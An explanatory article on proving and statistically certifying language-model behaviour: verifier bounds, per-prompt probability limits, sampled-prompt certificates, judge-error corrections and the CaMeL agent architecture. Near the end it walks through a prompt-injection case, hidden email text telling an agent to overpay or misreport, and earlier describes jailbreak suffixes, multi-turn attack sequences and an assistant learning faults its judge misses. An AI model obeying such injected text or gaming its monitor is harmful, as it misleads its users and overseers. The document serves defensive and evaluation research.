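Most language models are transformers, networks whose distinctive step is attention. For each token, a unit called an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the token's query by the token's own key and by the keys of all earlier tokens to get one score per key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

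The product of the query and the key is hard to bound because both can depend on the same input. Suppose both equal *x*, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product *x*² lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for −1 × 1, so it computes a range from −1 to 1. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding an attention head's exact worst case is NP-hard when the query varies and each input number has its own range, even with only two tokens. The problem is easy when the query is fixed, so softmax is not the main difficulty.

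Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers describing a token according to their variance, also loosens the bounds. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. If an attacker may move them by a total straight-line distance of 1, the squares of the individual changes add up to at most 1. A verifier that bounds each number separately must allow for all of them changing by nearly 1 at once, although only one can. Ataei calculates that this overstates the contribution of the squared changes to the variance by a factor of 767. The winning verifier often failed to certify the competition's small vision transformers, even though these have only two or three layers and, as Ladner and colleagues report, their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a simpler step.

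The errors also build up, because the range computed for one layer becomes the input range for the next. If each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks made the ranges twice as wide as necessary, the final range would be about 4,000 times too wide.

Ataei's method bounds a whole attention head at once. Its bounds were tighter than those from CROWN, the established method based on linear bounds, on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. However, bounding one head on a 13-token input took a median of more than six minutes, and the model has 144 heads. The certificates also do not extend to the model as a whole.

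Longer texts are even harder to certify. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) certified 18% of artificial test cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Its method gives the best possible bound from a separate range for each score, so a different calculation from the same ranges would not help. The cases also became harder as they got longer. The average margin left after the strongest attack found fell from about 0.25 at 4 tokens to 0.07 at 32. But it was still positive, so many of the uncertified cases were probably robust.

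### What counts as a small change to a sentence?

A pixel can become slightly brighter without changing what the picture shows. Words have no in-between values, and deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning.

One solution is to measure changes in the word vectors, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tries to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when the vectors of chosen words move by up to a set distance, aiming to cover attacks that swap words for synonyms. But vectors mostly reflect how people use words, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so a short distance does not guarantee a similar meaning. Nearly all the points within that distance also correspond to no word, so a proof may fail because of an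 input that nobody could type. Liu and colleagues tested ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, none of which writes text, and they still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

Another solution is to list the permitted replacements for each word. This avoids impossible inputs, but a 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has about 95 trillion versions, and somebody has to decide which synonyms are close enough. Earlier research mostly used film reviews, where a wrong answer does little harm. Ladner and colleagues report that the field never agreed on a common benchmark.

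### What safeNLP verifies

The designers of safeNLP, the largest benchmark in the 2026 competition, wanted to fill that gap with examples where mistakes matter. Half of the benchmark concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly, and the other half concerns medical queries. (The checks do not split exactly evenly between the two.) Each check starts from one sentence, such as "Are you a robot?", and the designers prepared it as follows:

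1. They produced variations with the same meaning by changing letters and words, and by asking a language model to paraphrase the sentence.
2. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. The benchmark uses 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

The verifier then has to show that a small classifier puts every point in the box in the right category. The classifier has two layers, with 128 ReLU units in the first and two outputs in the second, and is less than 1/30,000 the size of the largest image network in the competition.

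The two verifiers that settled all 1,080 checks proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist changes within such boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A customer may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpreting of the sentence.

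The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. A filter might reliably recognise that a customer is asking whether the chatbot is human, but proving this would not show that the chatbot then tells the truth.

### Missing definitions and closed weights

A specification for a chatbot's replies needs a rule that separates acceptable text from unacceptable text. For some tasks, a program can apply such a rule, for example by checking whether a formula is equivalent to the one in an answer key, or whether a reply contains an address from a list of private ones. But no program can decide in general whether a statement about the world is true, or whether advice will harm the person who follows it. Developers can use another model to judge the replies, but a proof would then show only that this model will rate them acceptable, not that they are harmless.

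Outsiders usually cannot run the verifiers described so far on the strongest models, because the verifiers calculate with a network's weights and the companies that have these models tend to keep the weights secret. A developer could run the verifier itself, but its customers would then have to trust the developer or find a way to check the result.

### Why "never" is usually false

Even with better verifiers and open weights, researchers could not prove that a chatbot never says something harmful, because the claim is usually false. Language models compute the probabilities of the next token with softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even the worst reply has some chance of appearing unless the software discards unlikely tokens before it picks one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues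 (2026) write in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the probability of harmful output is "rarely exactly zero" even after safety training.

A bad reply that would appear once in 10⁴⁰ attempts hardly matters, but users choose the prompt, and the right prompt can make an unlikely reply likely. In the simplest case, the user asks the model to repeat a sentence. Developers train models to refuse some such requests, but they cannot test every wording, and attackers keep finding ones that work. A perfect verifier asked to prove that a model never misbehaves would therefore probably return a counterexample. A true claim has to be narrower, such as how often the model misbehaves on a particular prompt.

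### Running totals for one prompt

BEAVER (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a verifier from Gagandeep Singh's group in Illinois, proves claims of this kind. It treats the possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It runs the model to get the probability of every possible next token and removes the branches that already break the rule. It then picks the unfinished reply with the highest probability and repeats these steps from there until it has used up its budget.

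BEAVER keeps running totals of the probability of replies it has found to follow or break the rule. Suppose the finished replies that follow the rule total 0.55, and the branches it has removed for breaking the rule total 0.10. The remaining 0.35 belongs to unfinished replies, which could all follow the rule or all break it. The true compliance rate is therefore between 0.55 and 0.90. If BEAVER then classifies another 0.07, of which 0.05 follows the rule and 0.02 breaks it, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.88.

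This range does not depend on a random sample of replies, so it has no confidence level. The model still chooses its tokens at random, but the limits on the resulting rate are certain, apart from possible rounding errors or bugs.

BEAVER needs the model's full list of token probabilities, about 150,000 entries, at every step. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet rarely provide these lists. BEAVER also needs a program that gives a definite yes or no on whether a reply breaks the rule. Ideally, the program can recognise a violation from the beginning of a reply, and nothing written afterwards can repair it. A ban on the file-deletion command `rm` works this way, so BEAVER can discard every reply that starts with `rm` at once. If the program can judge only finished replies, the bounds still hold, but BEAVER has to explore far more of the tree of possible replies.

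Suresh and colleagues tested four open-weight models on three tasks, running each model at most 100 times per prompt. In the algebra task, the model had to write a formula that solves a word problem. In the email task, it was given a person's name and could reveal their private address, which came from the published emails of the energy company Enron. In the code task, it completed a program after an instruction designed to make it write insecure code. The last two columns show the number of prompts for which BEAVER proved that the chance of a violation is above 10%.

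| Model | Algebra: average chance of a correct answer | Email: risky prompts | Code: risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% to 35.6% | 67 of 100 | 68 of 204 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.5% to 43.9% | 68 of 100 | 53 of 204 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.4% to 42.6% | 66 of 100 | 86 of 204 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% to 45.4% | 69 of 100 | 50 of 204 |

The algebra ranges prove that Llama 3.3 70B does better than Qwen3-30B-A3B on these 100 problems, because its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. The ranges do not show which of the two middle models is better.

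For comparison, the researchers drew complete replies at random and added up the probabilities of the different ones. With the same budget, this method identified only 15 to 20 risky email prompts per model and at most nine risky code prompts. BEAVER's advantage depends on the small budget, since 100 runs produce only about three random replies of 32 tokens.

All the replies in these tests were short, at most 32 tokens for algebra and code and 16 for email. As replies get longer, the probability spreads over more of them. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, the most likely reply of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%. At 300 tokens, it is about 2 in 100 trillion, and BEAVER would have to finish an impossible number of replies to raise the lower limit noticeably. It could still lower the upper limit if violations occur near the beginning of replies, so for long replies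 it is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than that it is safe.

### Rare harmful replies

BEAVER follows the most likely branches first, so it may never reach a harmful reply that appears once in a million attempts. Random sampling can also miss rare harmful replies. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling found four harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 1.0 but none at 0.7. When a sample contains no harmful replies, the usual statistical method gives only an upper limit on their probability.

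Nazeri and colleagues deliberately search for harmful replies. They collect harmful and harmless replies to the prompt and compare the average numbers inside the network for the two groups. The difference gives a direction associated with harm, and pushing the network in that direction during the search makes harmful tokens more likely. They then count each harmful reply they find at the probability the unmodified model gives it. If three different harmful replies have probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the chance of harm is at least 3.5 in a million. This lower limit is valid even if the search is crude, because a crude search can only miss harmful replies.

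They report lower limits above zero on the probability of a harmful reply from current language models, which ordinary sampling often cannot provide. For a prompt that people use a million times a day, a limit of 3.5 in a million would mean an average of at least 3.5 harmful replies a day. But a limit close to zero is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harm. The result also depends on the classifier or person who labels replies as harmful, and on the assumption that a reply that begins harmfully cannot become harmless later. A reply that quotes a scam message to warn about it would break that assumption.

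### Certificates against edited prompts

Some earlier work tried to extend guarantees from one prompt to all prompts that differ from it by a few edits. The best-known example is erase-and-check, a 2023 defence against attackers who add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions with tokens deleted, and the system refuses the request if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens at the end, deleting 0 to 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request. The attack therefore fails if the filter would have flagged that request by itself.

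The guarantee is valid, but extending it takes a lot of computation. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are 166,751 versions to check. Each extra check also makes it more likely that the filter will wrongly flag a harmless request. The guarantee covers only this wrapper around the model, not the model itself.

These certificates now seem to address one particular kind of attack. Someone who rewrites the whole request, invents a story around it, or negotiates for an hour, as the British retailer's customer did, makes far more than 20 edits. The idea is still useful for filters, because a guarantee against a few added tokens rules out one easy way of getting past them.

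### How far does a guarantee about one prompt go?

A guarantee about one prompt is of limited use for a shop's refund assistant. The prompt includes the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order details, so even a different name makes it a new prompt. By the second turn, it also includes the assistant's first reply, which was partly random. In one of BEAVER's tests, the gap between the upper and lower limits still averaged 6.5 percentage points after 100 seconds per prompt on a machine with four graphics cards. At that speed, checking only the opening message of 20,000 conversations would take 23 days.

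BEAVER needs a program that can recognise a violation, and if the shop has one, it may do better to run it on every reply and block any that fail. Like the limit on refunds, this would give a worst-case guarantee for any prompt. BEAVER is still useful when the check is impossible in normal operation, as in the algebra task, where it depends on an answer key. It can also show a developer how often a filter would have to block a reply.

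Guarantees about single prompts are stronger evidence against a model than for it. If a vendor says that its model does not reveal private addresses, one prompt proven to have a 10% chance of revealing one refutes the claim. A proof that another prompt is safe supports the vendor's claim only for that prompt. To learn about next month's customers, the shop would have to generalize from individual prompts to the whole range of requests, for instance by drawing prompts at random, as Lumos does.

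## What can be guaranteed by testing a random sample of prompts?

BEAVER's limits apply to one prompt at a time. Testing a random sample of prompts gives a guarantee about the whole population they came from, but no certainty about any particular prompt. The tester only has to send prompts and read replies, so the method also works on models whose developers keep the weights secret.

### From a count of failures to a limit

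The refund assistant's 1% limit came from a sample of this kind, drawn from last month's requests. To convert the number of breaches, *k*, in *n* independent conversations into an upper limit on the breach rate, testers usually apply a formula that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer breaches in *n* conversations would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no breaches, the condition is

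(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 conversations without a breach, the limit is 0.99%. One breach raises it to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not how reliable this particular assistant is. The method gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of such tests, when the shop happens to draw a sample with unusually few failures. Researchers often publish a two-sided interval instead, which adds a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 300 conversations without a failure, that interval runs from 0 to 1.2%.

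A test that allows no breaches will also reject some good assistants. An assistant with a true breach rate of 0.1% would fail a 300-conversation test about 26% of the time. If the shop instead tests 1,000 conversations and accepts up to four breaches, the limit is still below 1%, and this assistant passes more than 99% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% also meets the requirement, but it would pass the longer test less than half the time.

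### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

The number of clean conversations grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

| Breach rate to rule out | Conversations needed, with no breach | Time to collect them at 20,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Half a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Under 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | A month and a half |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 12.5 years |

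The shop cannot avoid the 12.5-year wait by replaying one month's 20,000 requests 150 times each. That would give a tight limit for those requests, but the shop would still have only 20,000 draws as evidence about customers in general.

The aviation target mentioned earlier is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, both from 1993, set out this problem for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini show that if nothing else is known about a system, one that has run for a long time without failure has only an even chance of doing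 so for the same length of time again. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has handled 300 conversations without a breach has about a 50% chance of getting through the next 300.

Running many copies of the software at once shortens the test, so a million simulated aircraft would need only about four months. But the simulator would have to produce dangerous situations about as often as the real world does, including ones nobody has thought of, and whatever checks the results would have to recognise a failure that occurs once in a billion hours.

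### Writing the distribution as a program

Most testers have described their prompt distributions informally and written new code for each. Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language, to make the distribution explicit. The programmer starts with a graph of items and the relations between them. The program picks connected items at random, puts them into a sentence, sends it to the model and records whether the answer was acceptable. In a medical example, it picks a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease that makes the drug dangerous, then asks which drug treats the first disease but is unsafe for patients with the second. Lumos runs the program as often as requested and calculates the interval.

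The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and all follow the same distribution. Each run must start from the same state, a judge model must mark each answer in a new session, and the tools must stay the same throughout the test. Ordinary test set-ups can break these conditions. If one test conversation refunds an order and the next customer asks about the same order, the second result depends on the first. If the model's provider installs an update halfway through, the sample mixes results from two versions of the assistant.

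Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that answer questions about pictures, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on scenes from a driving simulator. They drew 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather. Qwen2-VL correctly judged whether a right turn was possible in 78% to 88% of clear scenes, but in only 3% to 10% of scenes with heavy rain, which they call a critical safety failure. However, the road was always free in this test, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. In the published example, Qwen2-VL advised against turning because visibility was poor, which is excessive caution. Llava's result on braking is more worrying. In clear weather it correctly judged whether the car had to stop in only 19% to 30% of scenes, and in one scene it reported a clear road when there was a barrier straight ahead.

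Lumos can also combine random prompts with BEAVER's limits for each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues used this approach to find that Qwen3-4B had, on average, at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when given prompts designed to extract one.

### Bias, reading and dangerous conversations

Before Lumos, Gagandeep Singh's group at Illinois and its partners had certified three other properties of language models, each with its own distribution.

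| Property | What the program draws at random | Samples per certificate | Specifications | Who or what marks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual bias | Text placed before a fixed pair of prompts | 50 | 298 pairs, with up to three kinds of added text | Automatic bias detectors |
| Reading comprehension | The question, its wording and the order of the passages | 250 | 59, each with and without distracting text | A match with the correct option |
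| No dangerous answers in a conversation | The sequence of questions | 50 | 68 scenarios, with four ways to choose questions | GPT-4o |

In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether models treated groups differently when given pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race. They added random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts meant to bypass a model's safety training), or slightly altered versions of a jailbreak to the prompts. On the 250 gender pairs, nine models gave unbiased replies at least 99% of the time when nothing was added. With mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval for the rate of unbiased replies fell to 22%–42% for Mistral-7B, 44%–67% for GPT-3.5 and 80%–96% for GPT-4. GPT-4's replies had been unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form, so a fixed test with that one text would have missed the problem.

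Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Llama models stayed above 90%, partly because they often refused to answer, which counted as unbiased. Even if all 50 replies are unbiased, the lower limit is only 93%, so the study could not distinguish a model that is biased once in 100 replies from one that is biased once in 10,000. At 95% confidence, a dozen of the 250 certificates for a model could also be wrong.

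Chaudhary and colleagues published their reading study at a conference in 2026. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), an earlier version, gives detailed results. The program builds each question from a chain of facts, such as from a person to a birthplace to a country, and the answer is the last item. The model receives passages that contain the answer and chooses from several options. In the harder version of the test, the program shuffles the passages and adds others that could mislead the model.

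| Model | General knowledge | With distracting text | Medicine | With distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80%–89% | 64%–75% | 97%–100% | 92%–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80%–89% | 62%–74% | 97%–100% | 85%–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72%–83% | 43%–56% | 96%–99% | 89%–96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30%–41% | 22%–33% | 43%–56% | 39%–52% |

These are averages of the limits from 50 general specifications and nine medical ones. Marking the answers only requires a simple comparison of the options, so no judge model can distort the figures. However, the figures depend on the distribution the prompts are drawn from. For example, short chains of facts are more common than long ones, but the researchers deliberately made each permitted length equally likely. If they had drawn chains in their natural proportions, the same models would probably have received different certificates. The models are from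 2024, and newer ones may cope better with distracting text.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, covered 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they prepared 100 questions that were related to a dangerous request but less openly harmful. They used four methods to choose sequences of these questions at random. One ignored the relations between questions and sometimes added a jailbreak, two followed chains of related questions, and the fourth adapted to the model's refusals. A conversation counted as a failure if any reply gave the dangerous information.

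For each model and subject, the table shows the method with the highest risk. The limits are medians across scenarios.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55%–82% | 72%–94% |
| Mistral Large | 55%–82% | 65%–89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21%–49% | 43%–72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10%–34% | 32%–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1%–11% | 20%–47% |

A lower limit of 72% is strong evidence against DeepSeek-R1, because an attacker needs no special skill to pick questions at random. The upper limits are much weaker evidence in a model's favour. Claude Sonnet 4's upper limit of 11% applies only to these pools of questions and these ways of choosing them, and a determined attacker would use different questions and choose them differently.

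Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed tests underestimate risk. In 157 of 160 cybercrime specifications for DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for questions asked individually. But it was that far above the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations in only 22. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from testing whole conversations rather than from the statistical guarantee.

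### Does a 40% failure rate mean 40% of conversations?

Wang and colleagues write that if the certified interval is 40% to 60%, at least 40% of the possible sequences can lead to a catastrophic reply. This is correct only if every sequence is equally likely to be drawn.

Suppose a conversation consists of a first question and a related final question, which must be A or B. Only one question is related to A, while 99 are related to B, so there are 100 possible conversations. A program that picks the final question at random, and then a related first question at random, will choose the conversation ending in A half the time and each of the others with probability 1 in 198. If the model fails only in the conversation ending in A, its failure rate under this sampling method is 50%, although it fails in only 1% of the possible conversations.

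Two of the four methods in the study choose the last question first and work backwards through related ones, as in this example. The certified rate is still valid for conversations drawn this way, but it does not measure how many conversations are dangerous.

Even when all sequences are equally likely, a 40% failure rate could mean that the model fails every time in 40% of the conversations, or 40% of the time in all of them. A developer could try to block the first kind of failure by finding the dangerous conversations, but that would not work for the second kind.

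### When the limit stops applying

The Christmas rush can greatly increase the overall failure rate. Suppose the refund assistant breaks policy in 0.5% of ordinary conversations and in 10% of those about gifts returned without a receipt. If these gift conversations make up 2% of the total, the overall rate is about 0.7%. If they make up 20% after Christmas, the rate is 2.4%, even though the assistant is the same.

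The shop can still calculate a valid, though weaker, limit if it knows how much the new requests differ from the old ones. If at least 95% of them follow the old distribution, and the old limit was 1%, the overall failure rate cannot exceed about 6%, even if the assistant fails in every new kind of conversation.

No such adjustment works for an attacker who can choose any request and repeat it. A tester can include a particular attack method in the distribution, as Wang and colleagues did with questions that adapt to refusals, but the guarantee then covers only that method.

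The limit can also fail if the shop uses the test results to tune the assistant. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the instructions, each with a true breach rate of 1%, and tests each version on 299 new conversations. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no breaches, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If the shop picks that version and certifies that its breach rate is below 1%, the certificate is false.

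One remedy is to test the chosen version again on new conversations. Another is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, which raises the number of clean conversations needed for each version from 299 to 597. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) takes similar precautions when choosing instructions for a judge model that detects attacks. It divides the labelled examples into three sets: one for writing candidate instructions, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one for the final evaluation. It also separates malicious from harmless examples and uses the Clopper-Pearson limit to bound the share of attacks that the judge misses.

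Stopping early causes a similar problem. Nazeri and colleagues note that the limits jump as results arrive. If the 300th conversation is the first with a breach, the upper limit rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. A tester who watches the limit and stops as soon as it is low enough will issue false certificates more often than the stated 5%. To avoid this, the tester has to fix the sample size or the stopping rule in advance.

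### When the judge makes mistakes

People cannot mark thousands of conversations cheaply, so testers often use a judge model. Its mistakes change the result. If *d* is the share of real breaches that the judge detects and *f* is the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags, then

flagged rate = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × true rate.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of all conversations, detects 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations. The true breach rate is then (5 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 3.8%. With the same flagged rate and no false alarms, it would be 6.25%. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags conversations, but it does not correct for the judge's errors.

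In their study of gender bias, Chaudhary and colleagues checked the detector against human judgement, and the two agreed in 76% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the certified rates are too high or too low. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of replies to prompts with nothing added, so false alarms must have been rare there. It may have missed bias, in which case the models are less fair than their certificates suggest. It may also have made different mistakes on the jailbreak prompts.

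Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, provide a way to take such errors into account. People first mark a small sample, which gives estimates of *d* and *f*. The judge then marks a much larger sample. To certify that the true rate is below a target *a*, the tester calculates the flagged rate that the target would produce,

*t* = *f* + (*d* − *f*)*a*,

and requires the actual flagged rate to be lower than *t* by a margin. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of

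*t*(1 − *t*)/*N* + *a*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀.

Here *N* is the number of conversations in the judge's large sample, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of breaches and acceptable conversations in the human-labelled sample. The first term reflects chance variation in the judge's sample, and the others reflect uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

Suppose people mark 520 of the refund assistant's conversations and find 20 breaches. The judge detects 16 of these and wrongly flags 10 of the 500 acceptable conversations, which gives the 80% and 2% used above. It then flags 5% of another 10,000 conversations. The best estimate of the breach rate is 3.8%, but the shop cannot certify a rate below 5%. For that target, *t* is 5.9% and the margin is 1.3 percentage points, so the assistant passes only if the judge flags fewer than 4.6%. With the judge's error rates known exactly,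 the threshold would have been 5.5% and the assistant would have passed. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "Oracle Gap".

In this example, the 10,000 extra conversations hardly help. A flagged rate of 4.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.4%, and the shop could have certified the same target from the human marks alone with up to 17 breaches, or 3.3%. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which matters most when real breaches are rare. Feng and colleagues prove that their method beats human marking alone only if the judge is good enough, and they show how good it has to be. They acknowledge that an existing method, prediction-powered inference, often has a better chance of certifying a good model. The advantage of their method is that it shows which of the judge's errors is responsible when a test fails.

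The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both samples. That may stop being true if a developer trains the assistant to score well with the judge, because the assistant can learn to produce the faults that the judge misses.

### Certifying the judge itself

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a judge is wrong about a particular model's replies. Testing a finished judge on new examples would also give a bound, but labelled safety examples are scarce and developers may want to use all of them for training. The difficulty is the same as with the 20 versions of the instructions, because training selects one judge from an enormous number of possible ones and part of its score may be due to luck.

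For the same score, a PAC-Bayes bound gives a weaker guarantee for a more complex judge. In the version used here, complexity is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed an existing judge. A short description means that training had few alternatives to choose from, so a good score is less likely to be luck. Lamb and colleagues shorten the description by reducing the change to a few coarse numbers. In one example, they describe the change to an existing 32-layer safety model with one two-bit number per layer, which takes 64 bits. A 16-bit scale shared by all the layers brings the total to 80 bits, whereas a separate scale for each layer would bring it to 576.

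Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of the 5,000 examples used to train it. By their formula, its true error rate is at most about 16% with an 80-bit description and about 26% with a 576-bit one, at 95% confidence. Another 5,000 examples kept out of training, with the same 10% error, would have given a limit of 10.7%, so a developer with plenty of labelled data is better off testing on held-out examples. Lamb and colleagues reported useful bounds for five safety models on four benchmarks, and found that the complexity of the change mattered more than the size of the original model.

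The bound holds only while the judged model and the distribution of prompts stay the same. A useless judge can also have a low overall error rate. If 4% of conversations contain a breach, a judge that never flags anything is wrong only 4% of the time. The shop needs separate figures for missed breaches and false alarms to correct a measured breach rate for the judge's errors.

### Conformal methods

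A certificate can cover a model together with a filter, or with a rule for when the model should not answer. Conformal methods choose the settings of such a rule using a set of examples, called the calibration set, so that errors on new examples stay below a target. The guarantee requires new examples to come from the same source as the calibration set. The refund assistant, for instance, could answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the customer to a person. The shop would use past conversations to set the threshold.

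*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this approach to filtering. A guardrail model rates the safety of a reply one statement at a time. If the rating is too low, the software deletes the statement and has the language model write it again. Kang and colleagues then measure the remaining risk on the calibration set and calculate an upper limit on the risk for new prompts. They can also certify several settings at once by dividing the permitted error among them.

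However, risk here means 1 minus the guardrail's own score for "safe". If the guardrail gives a dangerous reply a score of 0.95, the reply counts as a risk of only 0.05. The guarantee therefore limits the risk calculated from the guardrail's scores, which may differ from the harm the replies do. Filtering could widen the difference, because the software rewrites a reply until the guardrail scores it as safe enough, and a dangerous statement that wrongly scores as safe will get through. To draw conclusions about actual harm, people would have to label a sample of the filtered replies.

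Letting a model decline to answer cannot make up for it being usually wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three methods on 716 configurations. At strict targets, the most effective method certified 80 of them, or 11%, and the least effective certified 51. Over five repetitions, the most effective method issued 409 certificates, and only one of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. On a set of open-ended factual questions where the average error was 80%, no configuration qualified even with a permitted error of 20%. For output in JSON, a standard data format, the average error was close to zero, and the method could certify the model without making it decline any requests.

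## Can the software around a model carry the guarantee?

The proven cap on the refund assistant's payments holds even when an attacker chooses the prompts, unlike a limit calculated from randomly drawn prompts. Several research groups are trying to extend this approach from one rule about refunds to everything an agent does. They aim to guarantee which actions the surrounding software will block even if an attacker takes control of the model.

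Research cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) found that filters for malicious text, and training models to ignore it, have generally failed against attackers who adapt to them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) instead proposes a checkpoint between the model and its tools, so that security does not depend on the model noticing an attack.

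*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) records that Simon Willison and others independently coined the term "prompt injection" in the summer of 2022. The defence against this threat draws on much older work. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) described how a computer system could label data and use the labels to control where the data may go.

### CaMeL and Ms Lee's email

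CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, uses two language models, called the planner and the reader here. Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, first published in 2025.

Suppose an employee of the online shop types a request: read Ms Lee's latest email about order 1182, refund the item she has sent back, send her a confirmation and summarise her complaint for me. Ms Lee bought a £30 kettle and a £300 coffee machine, and has returned only the kettle. Her email contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, with instructions for any AI that reads it. An ordinary agent puts the request and the email into the same prompt and may follow both. CaMeL would handle the job in four steps:

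1. The planner reads the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, gets the name of the returned item from it, looks up the price, pays the refund, sends a confirmation to the address in the order record and obtains a summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. Where a line depends on what the email says, the software calls the reader, which has no tools. The reader returns the name of the item and the text of the summary, and the planner sees neither.
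3. The software records where every value came from. The order number comes from the employee and the item's name from the email. A value calculated from others inherits their labels, so the refund amount carries the email's label too, because the email determined which price the program looked up.
4. Before each action, the software checks the values and their labels against a policy, which is also ordinary code. If the check fails, the software blocks the action or asks the employee to approve it.

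What happens next depends on what the hidden paragraph asks for.

| Hidden instruction | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund order 7731 as well | Nothing happens | The plan has no such step |
| Send the confirmation to another address | Nothing happens | The plan takes the address from the order record |
| Name the coffee machine as the returned item | The shop overpays by £270, unless the policy requires a warehouse scan of the item | The reader may return any item's name |
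| Mention in the summary that the shop promised £200 by telephone | The employee reads a false summary | There is no action to block |

Whatever the email contains, the software will carry out only actions in the plan, and only with data that the policy allows for each action. This worst-case guarantee would hold even if the attacker had trained the reader. It assumes that the software has no relevant bugs, that the order records are correct and that the request really came from the employee.

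The design does not guarantee that the plan matches what the employee meant. The planner can misunderstand an honest request and refund the wrong order with no attacker involved, so the design improves security much more than reliability. The false summary can still cause harm, because an employee who believes it may pay the £200 by hand.

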